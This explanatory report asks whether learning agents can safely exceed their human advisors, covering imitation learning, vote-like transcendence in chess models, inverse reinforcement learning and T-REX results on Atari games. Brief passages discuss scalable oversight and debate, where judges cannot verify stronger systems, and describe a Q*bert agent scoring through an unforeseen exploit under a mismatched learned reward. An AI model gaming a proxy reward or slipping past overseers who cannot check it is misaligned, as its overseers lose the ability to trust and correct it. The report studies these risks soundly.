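# Can an agent that defers to human advisors safely surpass their judgment?

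## What does it mean to surpass an advisor safely?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and learns from what follows. Many agents learn partly from a person, who shows the agent how to do a task, rates its attempts, gives it orders, or steps in to do the hard part. This report calls that person the advisor, though research papers also use mentor, teacher, demonstrator and supervisor, and the advisor can itself be a machine. An agent that always did what its advisor would have done would repeat the advisor's mistakes. If it departed from the advisor's choices, it might do better, or it might do a great deal of damage first. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and AI safety study how to get the improvement without the damage, and their evidence ranges from theorems to tournament records.

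### A surgical robot and its surgeon

A trainee surgeon watches, then assists, then operates under a senior surgeon's supervision, then operates alone, and sometimes becomes better than the senior. Robots have begun the early stages of this process. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and collected 849 usable recordings of appendix removals, many of them rehearsals, on four live rabbits. They trained a two-armed robot on the recordings and had it operate on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed keys to tell the robot which stage of the operation it had reached, and could take back control at any moment. The robot finished three of the four operations. In the other, the software that protects the arms' joints stopped the arms at the hand-over, before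 the learned behaviour had begun, and the team finished by hand.

The robot learned a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation. Here the situation is the camera picture, the positions of the two instruments and the stage of the operation, and the action is the next 1.6 seconds of movement.

A reward is a number that scores what happens at one step. The true reward is the measure of success that actually matters (here, roughly, a healthy animal without its appendix), whether or not anyone can write it down. Closeness to the advisor's recorded movements, which is easily mistaken for the true reward, was a poor guide to safe surgery when Yee and colleagues tested versions of their policy in a simulator. As they let more of the vision network adapt to the recordings, the average error in predicting the surgeon's movements fell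 from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which the robot forced an instrument more than a centimetre off its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. With 16 runs per version, the percentages are rough, but a change that large is hard to attribute to chance.

The return is the total reward over a whole course of action. Most definitions give later rewards less weight. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses

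U = (1 − γ) · (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

where Rₙ is the reward at step n and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. The factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future weighs more and more.

A trap is a situation that permanently lowers the return an agent can still achieve, whatever it does next. A severed artery can be a trap in surgery. In Kosoy's smallest example, an agent collects a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*, but taking action *b* even once moves it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped, so *a* leads to the state with no reward. An agent without help or prior knowledge cannot do well in both worlds.

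### How advice reaches an agent

Advice comes through quite different channels. In the surgical case they would look like this:

- Demonstrations: the surgeon operates while the agent records.
- Comparisons: the surgeon watches two attempts and picks the better one.
- Labels and ratings: the surgeon marks a scan as appendicitis, or gives an attempt seven out of ten.
- Orders and corrections: the surgeon speaks a command, pushes the arm aside or presses the stop button. A robot at Johns Hopkins University, which The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) describes, learned from videos of operations and then took spoken commands while it worked on a lifelike patient.
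- Delegation: the surgeon takes over for one step, and the agent watches.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula covers most of this list. They treat whatever the advisor does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the advisor tends to choose what scores well on the reward the advisor has in mind:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

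Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, the sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how reliably the advisor picks the better ones. If one of two attempts is better by one unit, an advisor with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and an advisor with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. To infer the reward from the advisor's choice, the agent starts with many candidate rewards and shifts weight towards those under which that choice was likely. Under this model, pressing a stop button also gives the agent information about the reward. The surgeon could have done nothing but pressed it, so halting was probably better than what the robot was about to do.

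The scheme remains in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to ratings and other types of feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch. It has two weaknesses. First, Jeon and colleagues warn that the options are often only implicit. The agent has no list of all the operations the surgeon might have performed, and if it guesses that list wrong, it can learn the wrong reward. Second, β accounts for random slips but not consistent error. If a surgeon always prefers the worse of two stitches because of a mistaken belief, the formula treats that surgeon just like one who values the stitch for its own sake.

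Delegation lets an agent learn from its advisor while leaving a choice it is unsure of to that advisor, which the other channels mostly don't allow. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can delegate at any step. The advisor then acts on the world in the agent's place, and the agent sees both the action and its result.

### Average, best and best possible

"Better than the advisor" is ambiguous when the advisor's performance varies or there is more than one advisor. A learner can be compared with the advisors' average, their best, or the best possible performance. Suppose three surgeons score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 per operation on some true reward between 0 and 1, and no policy could score above 0.95. A learner that reproduces the mixture of all three surgeons scores 0.8, their average, which is better than the weakest surgeon but worse than the strongest. The second level is the best surgeon's score,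 0.9. *Transcendence* (2024) uses that term for exceeding the best advisor, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the condition as R(h) > max R(fᵢ), meaning that the learner h must earn a higher average reward on the test cases than every single expert fᵢ. The third level is the best possible score, 0.95 here, which does not depend on any human's skill.

Even a single advisor's average performance differs from their best, because the average includes bad days and the best is what they achieve when nothing goes wrong.

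Learning theorists measure these gaps as regret, which is how much worse an agent does than a stated standard. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per step shrinks to zero as the task gets longer. How strong this guarantee is depends on the standard. Kosoy follows the usual convention and compares the agent with the best possible policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the advisor, who may be far from optimal, starting both from the same state. A third convention compares the agent, at each moment, with the best anyone could do from the state the agent has reached, so the lasting harm from its earlier mistakes doesn't count.

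Suppose three agents each perform 1,000 operations. The first settles at a score of 0.80 and the second at 0.92. The third falls into a trap on its first operation and scores 0 from then on. Their total regret is as follows.

| Standard | Agent at 0.80 | Agent at 0.92 | Agent in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors' average (0.80) | 0 | −120 | 800 |
| Best advisor (0.90) | 100 | −20 | 900 |
| Best possible (0.95) | 150 | 30 | 950 |
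| Best possible from where the agent now stands | 150 | 30 | under 1 |

By the last standard, an agent that enters a state of permanent misery counts as a success, because every action is equally bad from then on. Plaut and colleagues criticize part of the earlier literature for this. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to do well by a forgiving standard across a broad enough class of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

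The first row matters more for whether an agent can surpass its advisor. An agent can have no regret against its advisor without ever doing better than the advisor. The guarantee only sets a minimum for the agent's performance, so it allows negative regret, as in the middle column, but does not ensure it.

### Two senses of "safe"

Safety can mean avoiding irreversible harm while learning. Kosoy points out that most learning methods with proven performance assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable, and neither assumption suits surgery. Training entirely in a simulator helps only as far as the simulator resembles the operating theatre. Yee and colleagues had trained a program to recognise the stage of the operation from video. With the camera they used on the live animals, it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the control steps, so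 the surgeon had to press the keys. The robot could switch on the electric cutting current only after five separate checks, and it would have been stopped if it had drifted more than 5 millimetres from the entry point. Under the learned policy, the drift never exceeded 0.84 millimetres. The only readings above 5 millimetres that day came while humans were steering the arms by remote control. The robot did better than the people on this measure, but the trial did not compare them on the same manoeuvre.

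In the other sense, an agent surpasses its advisor safely if it still pursues what the advisor wants once it has passed the advisor's level. Most agents pursue a learned reward, which is an estimate of the true reward fitted to the advisor's behaviour, comparisons or ratings. The advisor can see where the estimate is off while the agent is less skilled, but this gets harder as the agent improves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting circularity, in which people want AI systems most where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgment to be confident that the systems are reliable there. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), such a method has to stay reliable even when the judge cannot reproduce the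 reasoning it is assessing.

An agent can be safe in one sense and not in the other. A surgical robot that defers to the surgeon on every doubtful incision may never injure anyone, but may still have learned to value short operations over thorough ones. Another robot may have exactly the right goal but cut an artery while it is still learning where arteries are. Asking for help addresses mistakes like this much more directly than it addresses a wrong goal.

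### Why the advisor cannot simply check

When the agent and the advisor differ, the advisor can see that they disagree but not which of them is right. The advisor therefore can't follow the obvious rule of letting the agent differ where it is right and overruling it where it is wrong.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) graded AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They first concluded that the strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had made errors on several problems. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with the agent's. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Without web search, however, the same agent rejected two solvable problems as impossible. In both situations,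 the graders initially saw only that the agent's answer didn't match the key. They could tell the cases apart because the problems had definite answers and the people who had set them were willing to redo the work, advantages that few advisors have.

Suppose an advisor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an agent answers 95% correctly, with independent errors. They disagree on 14% of the questions, and the agent is right in about two out of three of those disagreements. Always giving way to the agent would raise the advisor's accuracy from 90% to 95%, but the advisor would then accept every one of the agent's errors, including any that leads into a trap. Worse, if the advisor grades the agent against the advisor's own answers, the agent scores 86% and a perfect copy of the advisor scores 100%, even though the copy is less accurate.

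More effort by the advisor does not reliably help either. Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers written by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and let them research the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly reports that when a single AI argued for one answer, human judges became more confident but no more accurate. In the same experiments, a debate between opposing sides did make human judges more accurate, so an advisor's ability to tell good disagreement from bad depends on how the agent and advisor communicate.

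Whether an agent that defers to a fallible advisor can safely outperform the advisor therefore depends on how the agent uses the advisor. Copying, inferring a goal, training on labels and handing over decisions each limit the agent's performance differently, and some may not limit it to the advisor's level. When an agent does exceed that level, something other than the advisor's judgment of the right answer has to keep it out of traps and acting in the advisor's interests.

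## Can a learner that copies its teachers do better than they do?

The simplest way to learn from an advisor is to copy. Behavioural cloning, the most common form of imitation, treats copying as a prediction problem. Engineers record what the advisor saw and did at each step, then adjust a policy until it gives the recorded actions as high a probability as possible. In symbols, they look for the policy π that maximises

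Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is what the advisor observed at step t, aₜ is the action the advisor then took, and the sum runs over all the recordings. The method needs no reward and no trial and error, and it is now standard in robotics. According to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, nearly every recent large-scale effort of this kind has the robot predict a short run of actions at a time, as the rabbit-surgery robot did with its 1.6 seconds of movement. Language models begin in much the same way, by predicting the next word of text that people wrote.

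The formula doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. If a surgeon's hand slips in 2% of the recordings, the policy that fits those recordings best also slips 2% of the time. A perfect clone therefore earns the same average return as the advisor.

### How small copying errors grow

Real clones are imperfect, and in a long task the imperfections can feed on each other. Suppose a clone chooses differently from its advisor in a fraction ε of the situations the advisor meets. One wrong action may take the clone somewhere the advisor never went. It has no examples to copy there, so it is more likely to go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get:

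J(clone) ≤ J(advisor) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. T is squared because the first error can come at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows at most 10 units of extra cost in a 100-step task. In a 1,000-step task it allows 1,000 units, which would mean failing at every step.

Some tasks are this unforgiving. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Suppose the learner errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to use its own output instead, an error persists until a second error cancels it. Over 100 steps, this works out to about 29 mistakes on average, rather than the 1 that a 1% error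 rate might suggest.

In their remedy, called DAgger, the learner acts, and the advisor then says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains on these answers along with the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The learner then does worse than the advisor by at most uTε, where ε now counts errors in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the total result if the advisor takes over immediately afterwards. If the advisor can recover within a few steps, u is small. Nobody can recover from a trap, so there u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain cloning's. The learner also has to make its mistakes before anyone can correct them. Ross and colleagues tested the method in a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where such mistakes harm nobody.

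Even plain cloning can avoid quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic formula above can keep the learner's shortfall relative to its advisor growing only in proportion to T. This result assumes that the advisor always acts the same way in the same situation, that one policy serves for every step, and that the learner can represent the advisor's policy. Foster and colleagues also proved that if the advisor's choices vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in some tasks, although growth can become linear again where wrong actions are easy to recover from. Quadratic growth can also remain if the learner needs a separate policy for each step.

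Robots have a harder time, because their actions are continuous movements and a copy is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the ratio of a smooth, deterministic clone's errors in use to its errors on the recordings can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system damps small disturbances. Their result leaves open some possible remedies, including demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations and less simple policies, such as those that predict several actions at once. Lazzati and colleagues studied why predicting several actions works. In 90 simulated tasks, they could predict a person's action better from what the person had seen ten steps earlier than from the current view. They also found that a policy trained on sequences of actions behaves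 like a group of slightly different policies, which makes it more robust than any one of them.

All of these theorems measure how far a clone falls below its advisor. The best they promise is that the difference shrinks to nothing.

### When the advisor sees more than the learner

Even with a perfect fit, the learner can do far worse than the advisor if the advisor acts on information that the learner lacks. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021) call the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap and illustrate it with a game of "poisoned doors".

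There are four doors. The first needs a code and always has a reward of 1 behind it. The other three open freely. One of them, picked at random each round, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two have −2. The advisor knows which door is the good one, opens it at once and earns 2 every time. The learner cannot tell the three doors apart. In the recordings the advisor opened each of them a third of the time, so the policy that fits best picks one of the three at random and earns on average

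(2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −2/3

Someone who knew nothing about the three doors would do best to enter the code and take the 1. But the advisor never needed the code, so it isn't in the recordings, and more recordings from the same advisor wouldn't help. With 100 doors, the clone's average falls to −1.96, while the first door still gives 1.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general rule behind the example. When different true situations look the same to the learner, the clone's policy is the average of what the advisor would do across them. In the example, each of the advisor's choices was right for its own round, but their average is a bad bet. A robot with only a camera would have the same problem if it copied a surgeon who decides by the feel of the tissue.

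Their solution trains the learner by imitation where it can reproduce the advisor's choices, and by reward where it can't. In the doors game, learning from reward means trying codes until one works. The learner therefore needs a second source of information and must be able to tolerate failed attempts.

### Copying moves or winning games

The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison between copying people and learning from results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. The other, part of the program AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Before each move, a search procedure explored possible continuations, and training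 taught the network to predict both the moves that the search favoured and who would win.

The human-trained network correctly predicted the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player was much stronger, and it overtook the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training.

Silver and colleagues show the final margin between these two players only as a gap between curves on a graph, but a match between two related programs gives an idea of the scale. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and had some hand-designed features, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A gap of that size corresponds to about 87 expected wins in 100 for the stronger player.

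AlphaGo Master is also evidence against reading too much into the comparison. It began as a copy of human play, and it beat the strongest human professionals 60–0. Copying did not cap its strength because it was then trained on the results of games. The first AlphaGo was trained in the same order, and Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper describes the second stage as moving the network towards "the correct goal of winning games" and away from predictive accuracy. A pure clone stays at human level because it is trained only to match people, so it loses points whenever it finds a better move than theirs.

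Switching to a better target is easy in Go because the rules define the true reward exactly and losing a few million practice games does no damage. Surgery has neither advantage, so an agent there would have to get its target another way, for example by inferring the surgeon's goal from the surgeon's behaviour.

### How advisors outvote their own mistakes

However, a learner that only copies its advisors, without any reward, can surpass them if their mistakes differ.

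Suppose three advisors answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single advisor. With 101 such advisors, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If advisors who are each right 60% of the time all make the same errors, their majority is also right 60% of the time, however many of them there are. Real groups fall somewhere between identical and independent errors. Suppose every advisor gets the same fifth of the questions wrong and is right on 75% of the rest, which still comes to 60% overall. A vote of 101 advisors then reaches 80%, and adding more advisors cannot raise it. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each of 101 independent advisors is right only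 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

A clone of many advisors contains such a vote, even though nobody programmed one. If 60% of the recorded choices in some situation were A, the best-fitting policy gives A a probability of 60%. What happens next depends on a setting called the temperature, τ, which engineers choose when they put the model to use. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In a choice between A and one alternative:

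| Temperature τ | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| close to 0 | almost 100% |

At temperature 1, the clone acts like an advisor drawn at random. Near 0, it does whatever most of the advisors did.

### The theorem behind transcendence

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem and tested it on chess. They imagine a number of advisors, one of whom, picked at random, supplies the answer to each training example. A learner with unlimited data ends up with the plain average of the advisors' policies:

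f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Here k is the number of advisors and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that advisor i gives answer y in situation x. At temperature 1, the learner's expected reward is the average of the advisors' expected rewards. An average can't be larger than its largest member, so the learner can't do better on average than the best advisor, no matter how much data it has.

A second result is that the learner outperforms the best advisor at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always making the most common choice would also outperform that advisor. This nearly restates the question, so the useful part is finding cases where the most common choice is a good one, and Zhang and colleagues prove two such cases.

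In the first case, a single advisor knows the right answer but, with some fixed probability, picks at random instead. The right answer is still the advisor's most common choice, so a learner that copies the advisor recovers a flawless policy when it samples at a low temperature.

In the second, each advisor is perfect in one area and guesses elsewhere. Suppose there are ten advisors and a chess position with twenty legal moves, only one of them good. The specialist plays the good move, and the other nine choose at random, so each of them plays it with probability 1/20. In the average, the good move gets (1 + 9/20) / 10 = 14.5% and each bad move gets 4.5%, so the good move wins the vote even though nine of the ten advisors are guessing.

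The proofs assume that every test situation could have occurred in training and that all the advisors face the same mix of situations. The two special cases also assume that errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Human errors aren't spread that evenly, so we need experiments to find out whether the effect occurs in practice.

### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang and colleagues trained three small language models on about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. The first model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. The models processed each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character. Their input never included a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the team had each play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at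 three strength settings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. That gain is large, since under the usual rating formula a 1450-rated player should score about 93% against a 1000-rated one. At temperature 1 neither model exceeded its cap, which is consistent with the theorem. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

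Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each of the 1000-capped model's moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to 39.95%, but some positions gained more than 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. These results fit the idea that weak players often play sensibly until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

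The team attributes the third model's failure to too little diversity among its advisors. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in the 1500 group spread their choices over fewer moves than those in the 1300 group, who varied less than those in the 1000 group. The team suggests that the weakest players choose roughly as 1500-rated players would, with random errors added, while the difference between 1500 and 2000 is more than random error. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from three models and mostly from opening and endgame positions, because most middlegame positions occur only once. A network of this size that plays without a board might also struggle to get past 1500, whatever games it learns from. An artificial test supports the diversity explanation more directly. Zhang and colleagues gave five simulated advisors noisy versions of a correct rule, and the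 learner beat the best of them when the advisors differed a lot and the temperature was low.

Chess programmers had seen the effect before in Maia, a family of programs that imitate players at nine rating levels. Each program plays above the level it learned from. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* explains that playing the lowest version is more like facing a committee of 1100-rated players than a single one, because their individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia still makes many human-like blunders, presumably those common at that level.

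### When each advisor knows something different

Scattered errors are one of three sources of improvement that Abreu and colleagues distinguish. They tested all three by training language models on facts about invented people and places, so that the models could not have learned the answers beforehand.

The first way a learner can do better than its teachers is by, in effect, taking a vote among them. In one simulation, 100 advisors each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1. The vote worked even though the advisors were usually wrong, because their errors were spread across many possible answers and no single wrong answer got much support. That would not be true of yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

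The second source is selection, in which the model relies on whoever knows the subject. It works if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% on an even mix of questions. If each wrote half the text in both fields, a copy at temperature 1 would also score 70%. If each wrote 90% of the text in their own field, the copy would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%, still at temperature 1. The theorem in *Transcendence* rules out such a gain at temperature 1 only because it assumes that every advisor contributes equally everywhere. In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each simulated advisor knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough advisors and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

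The chess program in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) combines models that each learned from one grandmaster's games, with a component that selects which of them to use. It beat programs of the same size whose parts had learned from randomly shuffled games. This suggests that mixing different advisors' games loses something useful. The result doesn't show that the program surpasses grandmasters, since the strength tests used Stockfish's weakest setting, level 0.

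The third source comes closest to new knowledge. Abreu and colleagues tested models on questions that required combining facts from different advisors, such as who founded the town where a person was born. One advisor might know the person's birthplace and another might know who founded that town, but none knew both. A model that answered directly got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. Letting it write out the intermediate step first raised this to over 60%. The model answered questions that none of its advisors could have answered alone, but every fact it used came from one of them. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

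### Errors that everyone shares

Removing scattered errors is valuable for an agent that has to be safe as well as skilled. If one surgeon in fifty occasionally cuts too deep, a vote among them discards that cut. The learner also stays close to what its advisors do, because it only picks actions that many of them have taken in similar situations.

Staying this close to its teachers also limits the learner, because a vote among them can't pick a move that none of them plays. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that human players had not known, and averaging over human games could not have produced them. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe their result as the removal of errors, with no sign of new reasoning.

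Averaging doesn't remove errors that the advisors share, and Abreu and colleagues point out that people who are not experts in a subject often have the same misconceptions about it. A capable model that learns from a single weaker model's labels may be in a similar position, because no other labels outweigh that model's consistent mistakes. Low temperature can then do harm. Suppose the nine chess players who don't know the position all choose the same tempting bad move. That move gets 90% in the average, and the specialist's good move gets 10%. A copy at temperature 1 would still play the good move one time in ten. At a temperature near 0 it almost always plays the bad one, and if that move leads into a trap, the learner falls into it more often than its advisors did.

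## Can a learner work out what its teacher was aiming at and do it better?

A learner needs some idea of what its advisors are trying to achieve before it can find an action that none of them takes. People infer such goals easily. Someone watching a clumsy surgeon close a wound can see that the surgeon wants even stitches, although none of the stitches are even. A learner that inferred this goal from recordings of the surgeon could sew more evenly than the surgeon does in any of them.

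Inverse reinforcement learning tries to calculate which reward would explain an advisor's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, with won games as the reward. Once the learner has inferred a reward from the advisor's behaviour, it can run ordinary reinforcement learning on it and may find a better way of earning that reward than the advisor's.

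### Why the standard form stops at the teacher's level

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because no action is better than another. The learner therefore needs a rule for choosing among rewards, and the usual rule is to pick one under which the advisor's behaviour looks nearly optimal. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) argues that this rule is why earlier methods failed to do much better than their advisors.

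Suppose a surgeon closes a wound with ten stitches in 90% of the recordings and with eight in the other 10%, and that eight is better. Under the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with β = 1, the reward that best fits these recordings is higher for ten stitches than for eight by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. A learner that maximises this reward will use ten stitches every time, so it keeps the surgeon's bad habit and drops the better exceptions. If the eight-stitch closures had been slips, the learner would have removed those slips, much as a clone does at low temperature.

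A learner can escape this if it has more information. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof that a learner can outperform its advisor if it knows in advance which features of a situation are good and which are bad. That is a lot to know. Their own method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), needs only a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best.

### How T-REX learns from a ranking

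T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, and it doesn't require any of them to be good. A neural network looks at a situation and outputs a number, its learned reward for that situation. Adding these numbers over a whole demonstration τ gives a total, R̂(τ). Training adjusts the network until the totals agree with the ranking as well as possible, by making this loss small:

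L = − Σ log [ exp R̂(τⱼ) / (exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)) ]

The sum runs over pairs of demonstrations in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. The fraction is the choice formula with two options and β = 1. If a pair's totals are one unit apart, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when they are in the right order and 1.31 when they are in the wrong order.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on old Atari video games, with twelve demonstrations of each. These make only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a network on screen images. For all but one game, they therefore cut 6,000 pairs of short clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and gave every clip the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good demonstration has bad stretches. To reduce these errors, they never started the clip from the better demonstration earlier than the clip from the worse one. The exception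 was the racing game Enduro, where they used thinned-out versions of whole demonstrations because a learner trained on short clips scored nothing.

In the last step, a standard reinforcement learning program played 50 million frames of each game, trying to maximise the learned reward. Brown and colleagues had blanked out the score on the screen, so neither the network nor the program had access to it. They used the score only to rank the demonstrations and measure the result.

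In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and better games have fewer bricks left. A reward that rises as bricks disappear fits the ranking, and it keeps rising past the point where the best demonstration stopped. The screen that the trained network scored highest had many of its bricks gone. T-REX depends on such trends continuing beyond the demonstrations, which can't be confirmed from the ranking.

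### What T-REX achieved

The table gives the average score of the best of three training runs. For the last column, people watched videos of the same demonstrations and ranked them.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
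| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

The learner beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it was given true rankings. A cloning method did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. This is good evidence that rankings provide information that the demonstrations alone do not.

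But the advisors in these tests were weak. They were game-playing programs that Brown and colleagues had stopped early in training, which left a lot of room to improve on them. Brown and colleagues also quote results from an earlier method that learned from much stronger demonstrations and 3,400 comparisons. On Beam Rider, that learner scored only 4,100, far below its best demonstration's 19,844, but it still outscored T-REX, so beating a weak advisor doesn't show that a learner plays well.

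The same is true of the simulated robots that Brown and colleagues trained to run. In the worst set of demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, the best run covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX learned from that set to cover 46.9, while a program trained on the true reward covered 199. The demonstrations showed the robot crawling, and the learner also crawled, but faster. With better demonstrations, which reached 89.9, it covered 143.4. On the four-legged Ant, it covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

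Human rankings are closer to how T-REX would be used in practice, since someone who could compute the true score would have little need for it. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of games to online workers and took the majority of six answers for each pair. The majority agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs in seven of the games and on 58.6% in Enduro. The learner still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Ranking accuracy alone does not explain which five, since the learner did well in Beam Rider with the second-least accurate ranking, while in Pong, where the workers were right about 80% of the time, the result dropped from −2 to −13.

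The team also used demonstrations by human novices, ranked by true score. The learner beat the best novice in three of five games: Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600).

Sometimes nobody has to rank the demonstrations. When Brown and colleagues ordered the robot demonstrations by when the program produced them during training, assuming that later ones were better, most results were about as good as with true rankings. A learner could perhaps do the same by watching a trainee surgeon practise, as long as the trainee is improving.

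### Hero, Pong and Q*bert

The three games where the learned reward matched the true score poorly went wrong in different ways.

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and the first to 21 points wins. The demonstrator lost every game the learner was shown. Brown and colleagues found that the learner came to prefer long games without a clear win or loss. That preference makes some sense among bad players, because the less bad ones probably take longer to lose, but not among good players, who win quickly. Longer games went with better play within the demonstrations, but this stopped being true just above their level, and the learner also stopped improving there, with a score of −2.

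T-REX scored zero on Hero, a game in which the player moves through a maze, blows up walls, destroys enemies and rescues people. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity, and they note that the two games where T-REX failed with novice demonstrations also involved navigating mazes and pursuing several aims at once. The cloning method scored 2,167 on Hero, so a learner that pursues a wrong guess about its advisor's aim can do worse than one that copies the advisor poorly.

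Q*bert is a stranger case, because the learner's mistaken aim happened to earn it an excellent true score. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, chased by a snake called Coily. The learner found a repeatable way to lure Coily over the edge, which earns points each time and which no demonstration contained. But the learned reward predicted the true score badly, so the learner can't have succeeded by understanding the game's aim well. If a surgical robot scored forty times better than its advisor by a method nobody had seen, that would be a reason to stop it and investigate.

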